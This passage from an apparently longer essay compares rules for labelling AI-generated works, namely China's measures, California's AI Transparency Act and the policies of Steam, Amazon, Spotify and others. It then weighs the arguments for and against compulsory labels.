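China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require more disclosure to the public. AI-generated content that might confuse people must carry a visible or audible label, as well as a hidden one in the file. Platforms must check for the hidden label and display a notice if they find it. If it is missing, they must mark the work as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares that it is, or as suspected AI-generated when their own software finds signs of AI. Viewers may therefore learn how sure the platform is, which they couldn't from a plain "made by AI" label. Users can ask a generator for a copy without the visible label, but they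 then become responsible for declaring that it is AI-generated.

California's AI Transparency Act leaves more of the checking to the viewer. Under amendments from October 2025, it applies from 2 August 2026 to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and sound, and offer a free tool that detects it. The Act doesn't cover text. Whoever makes the picture can choose whether to add a visible label. Marta could find out about the harbour if she were suspicious enough to check, but most people who like a picture have no reason to be. The same amendments require large online platforms to show users the available provenance data from January 2027.

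### What platforms disclose

Platforms' own rules often decide what people see in practice, and these vary a good deal.

| Platform | Rule | What the audience sees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Developers must declare AI-generated content that ships with a game, but not AI tools used along the way | A note on the game's page | *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* |
| Amazon's self-publishing service | Authors must tell Amazon about AI-generated content | Nothing | Dibia |
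| Deezer | Deezer labels AI-made songs | A tag | VIVE |
| Spotify, August 2025 | Artists may use any tools, but may not mislead listeners or impersonate others | Nothing, unless the artist mentions it | GBH |

Amazon asks authors for exactly the information that buyers would want, but doesn't share it with buyers. In September 2025, Spotify announced support for an industry standard that lets record companies and distributors list AI contributions in a song's credits, though this depends on somebody volunteering the information.

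YouTube and TikTok had already begun requiring uploaders to label realistic AI-made scenes. These rules are mainly meant to stop people from mistaking invented events for real ones. An AI-made image of a harbour in the style of a painting doesn't mislead anyone about an event, so it may not need a label, even if every viewer wrongly believes that a person painted it.

### The case against compulsory labels

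Most people tell pollsters they want labels, but one reasonable argument against requiring them is that they invite prejudice. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports that game developers complain Steam's label brings bad reviews however good the game is and however little AI they used. Experiments give them some support, since the same work usually scores lower with an AI label.

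But a lower score isn't proof of prejudice. Customers also buy fewer eggs when the box says the hens live in cages, and few people think the farmer has a right to leave this out because the eggs taste the same. If people care how a work was made, a label lets them act on it. The complaint of prejudice is fairer when the label changes what people think they see, as with the critics who found fault with Monet's reflections. Even a true label can mislead people about a game if it makes a working game seem broken.

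Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, thinks that AI labels "make no sense" in a game shop because AI will have a part in nearly all future production. He compares them to a notice about which programming language the developers used, but few players have ever refused to buy a game because of its programming language. He may be right about the future, and a label on every game would be useless. In that case, the sensible response is to make labels more specific, so that a buyer can distinguish a game with AI-written code from one with AI-made characters.

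Work that mixes AI with human effort is the hardest to cover with a simple label. The Commission's guidelines exempt standard editing, such as removing red eyes from a photograph or correcting spelling, from the duty to mark files. Adding or removing a person does require a mark if it changes what the picture means. Many ordinary pictures fall between these cases, such as one that an illustrator sketches by hand, colours with AI and then repaints for two days.

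A single "made with AI" label would cover both a picture by an artist who made part of it herself and one that somebody produced from a typed line. The experiments by Raj and colleagues suggest that the public would give her little credit for her own work, since readers marked down stories by "a person using AI" almost as much as stories by AI alone. A rule that penalizes her as much as the person who typed one line gives her a reason to do less of the work herself, or to lie about using AI.

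*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* suggests disclosing which parts of a game are AI-made, why the developers used AI and what people did to the results. Two truthful sentences about this would help Marta more than a badge, but they would be harder to check. Players on Steam already catch developers who admit only to AI-made sound when the pictures also show obvious signs of AI, and they give those developers no credit for what they admitted.

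Every kind of label is difficult to enforce. Software can read a hidden mark if it is still there, but a work without one may be old, made by a person, or made with a generator that ignored the law. If regulators relied on detection software instead, they would repeat the r/Art moderators' mistake of judging how a work was made by how it looks. They would also mostly punish careless people. Dibia cites research in which leading detectors caught 97% of literary prose taken straight from a prompt, but only 3% of prose from a model further trained on one author's books.

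Some critics of compulsory labels would rather let human artists label their own work. The effort would then fall on the people who stand to gain from the label, and artists such as Revoy already publish recordings of themselves drawing. But artists who haven't changed how they work would have to prove that they don't use AI, and dishonest sellers could copy the label. The label also might not raise prices. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, consumers did not offer more for a game when a label credited it to a person, though that person had also used AI.

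Finally, some art depends on the audience not knowing how it was made. An accurate caption would have prevented SHL0MS from making his point about Monet and Elias Marrow from testing a museum's visitors. The lighter EU duty partly meets this objection by letting artists disclose the AI without spoiling the work, but even an unobtrusive notice would defeat a work whose whole point is concealment. A rule could allow the artist to reveal the truth afterwards, as researchers do when they deceive participants. That delay would be harder to justify for a print that is for sale, because the buyer would pay before finding out what she had bought.
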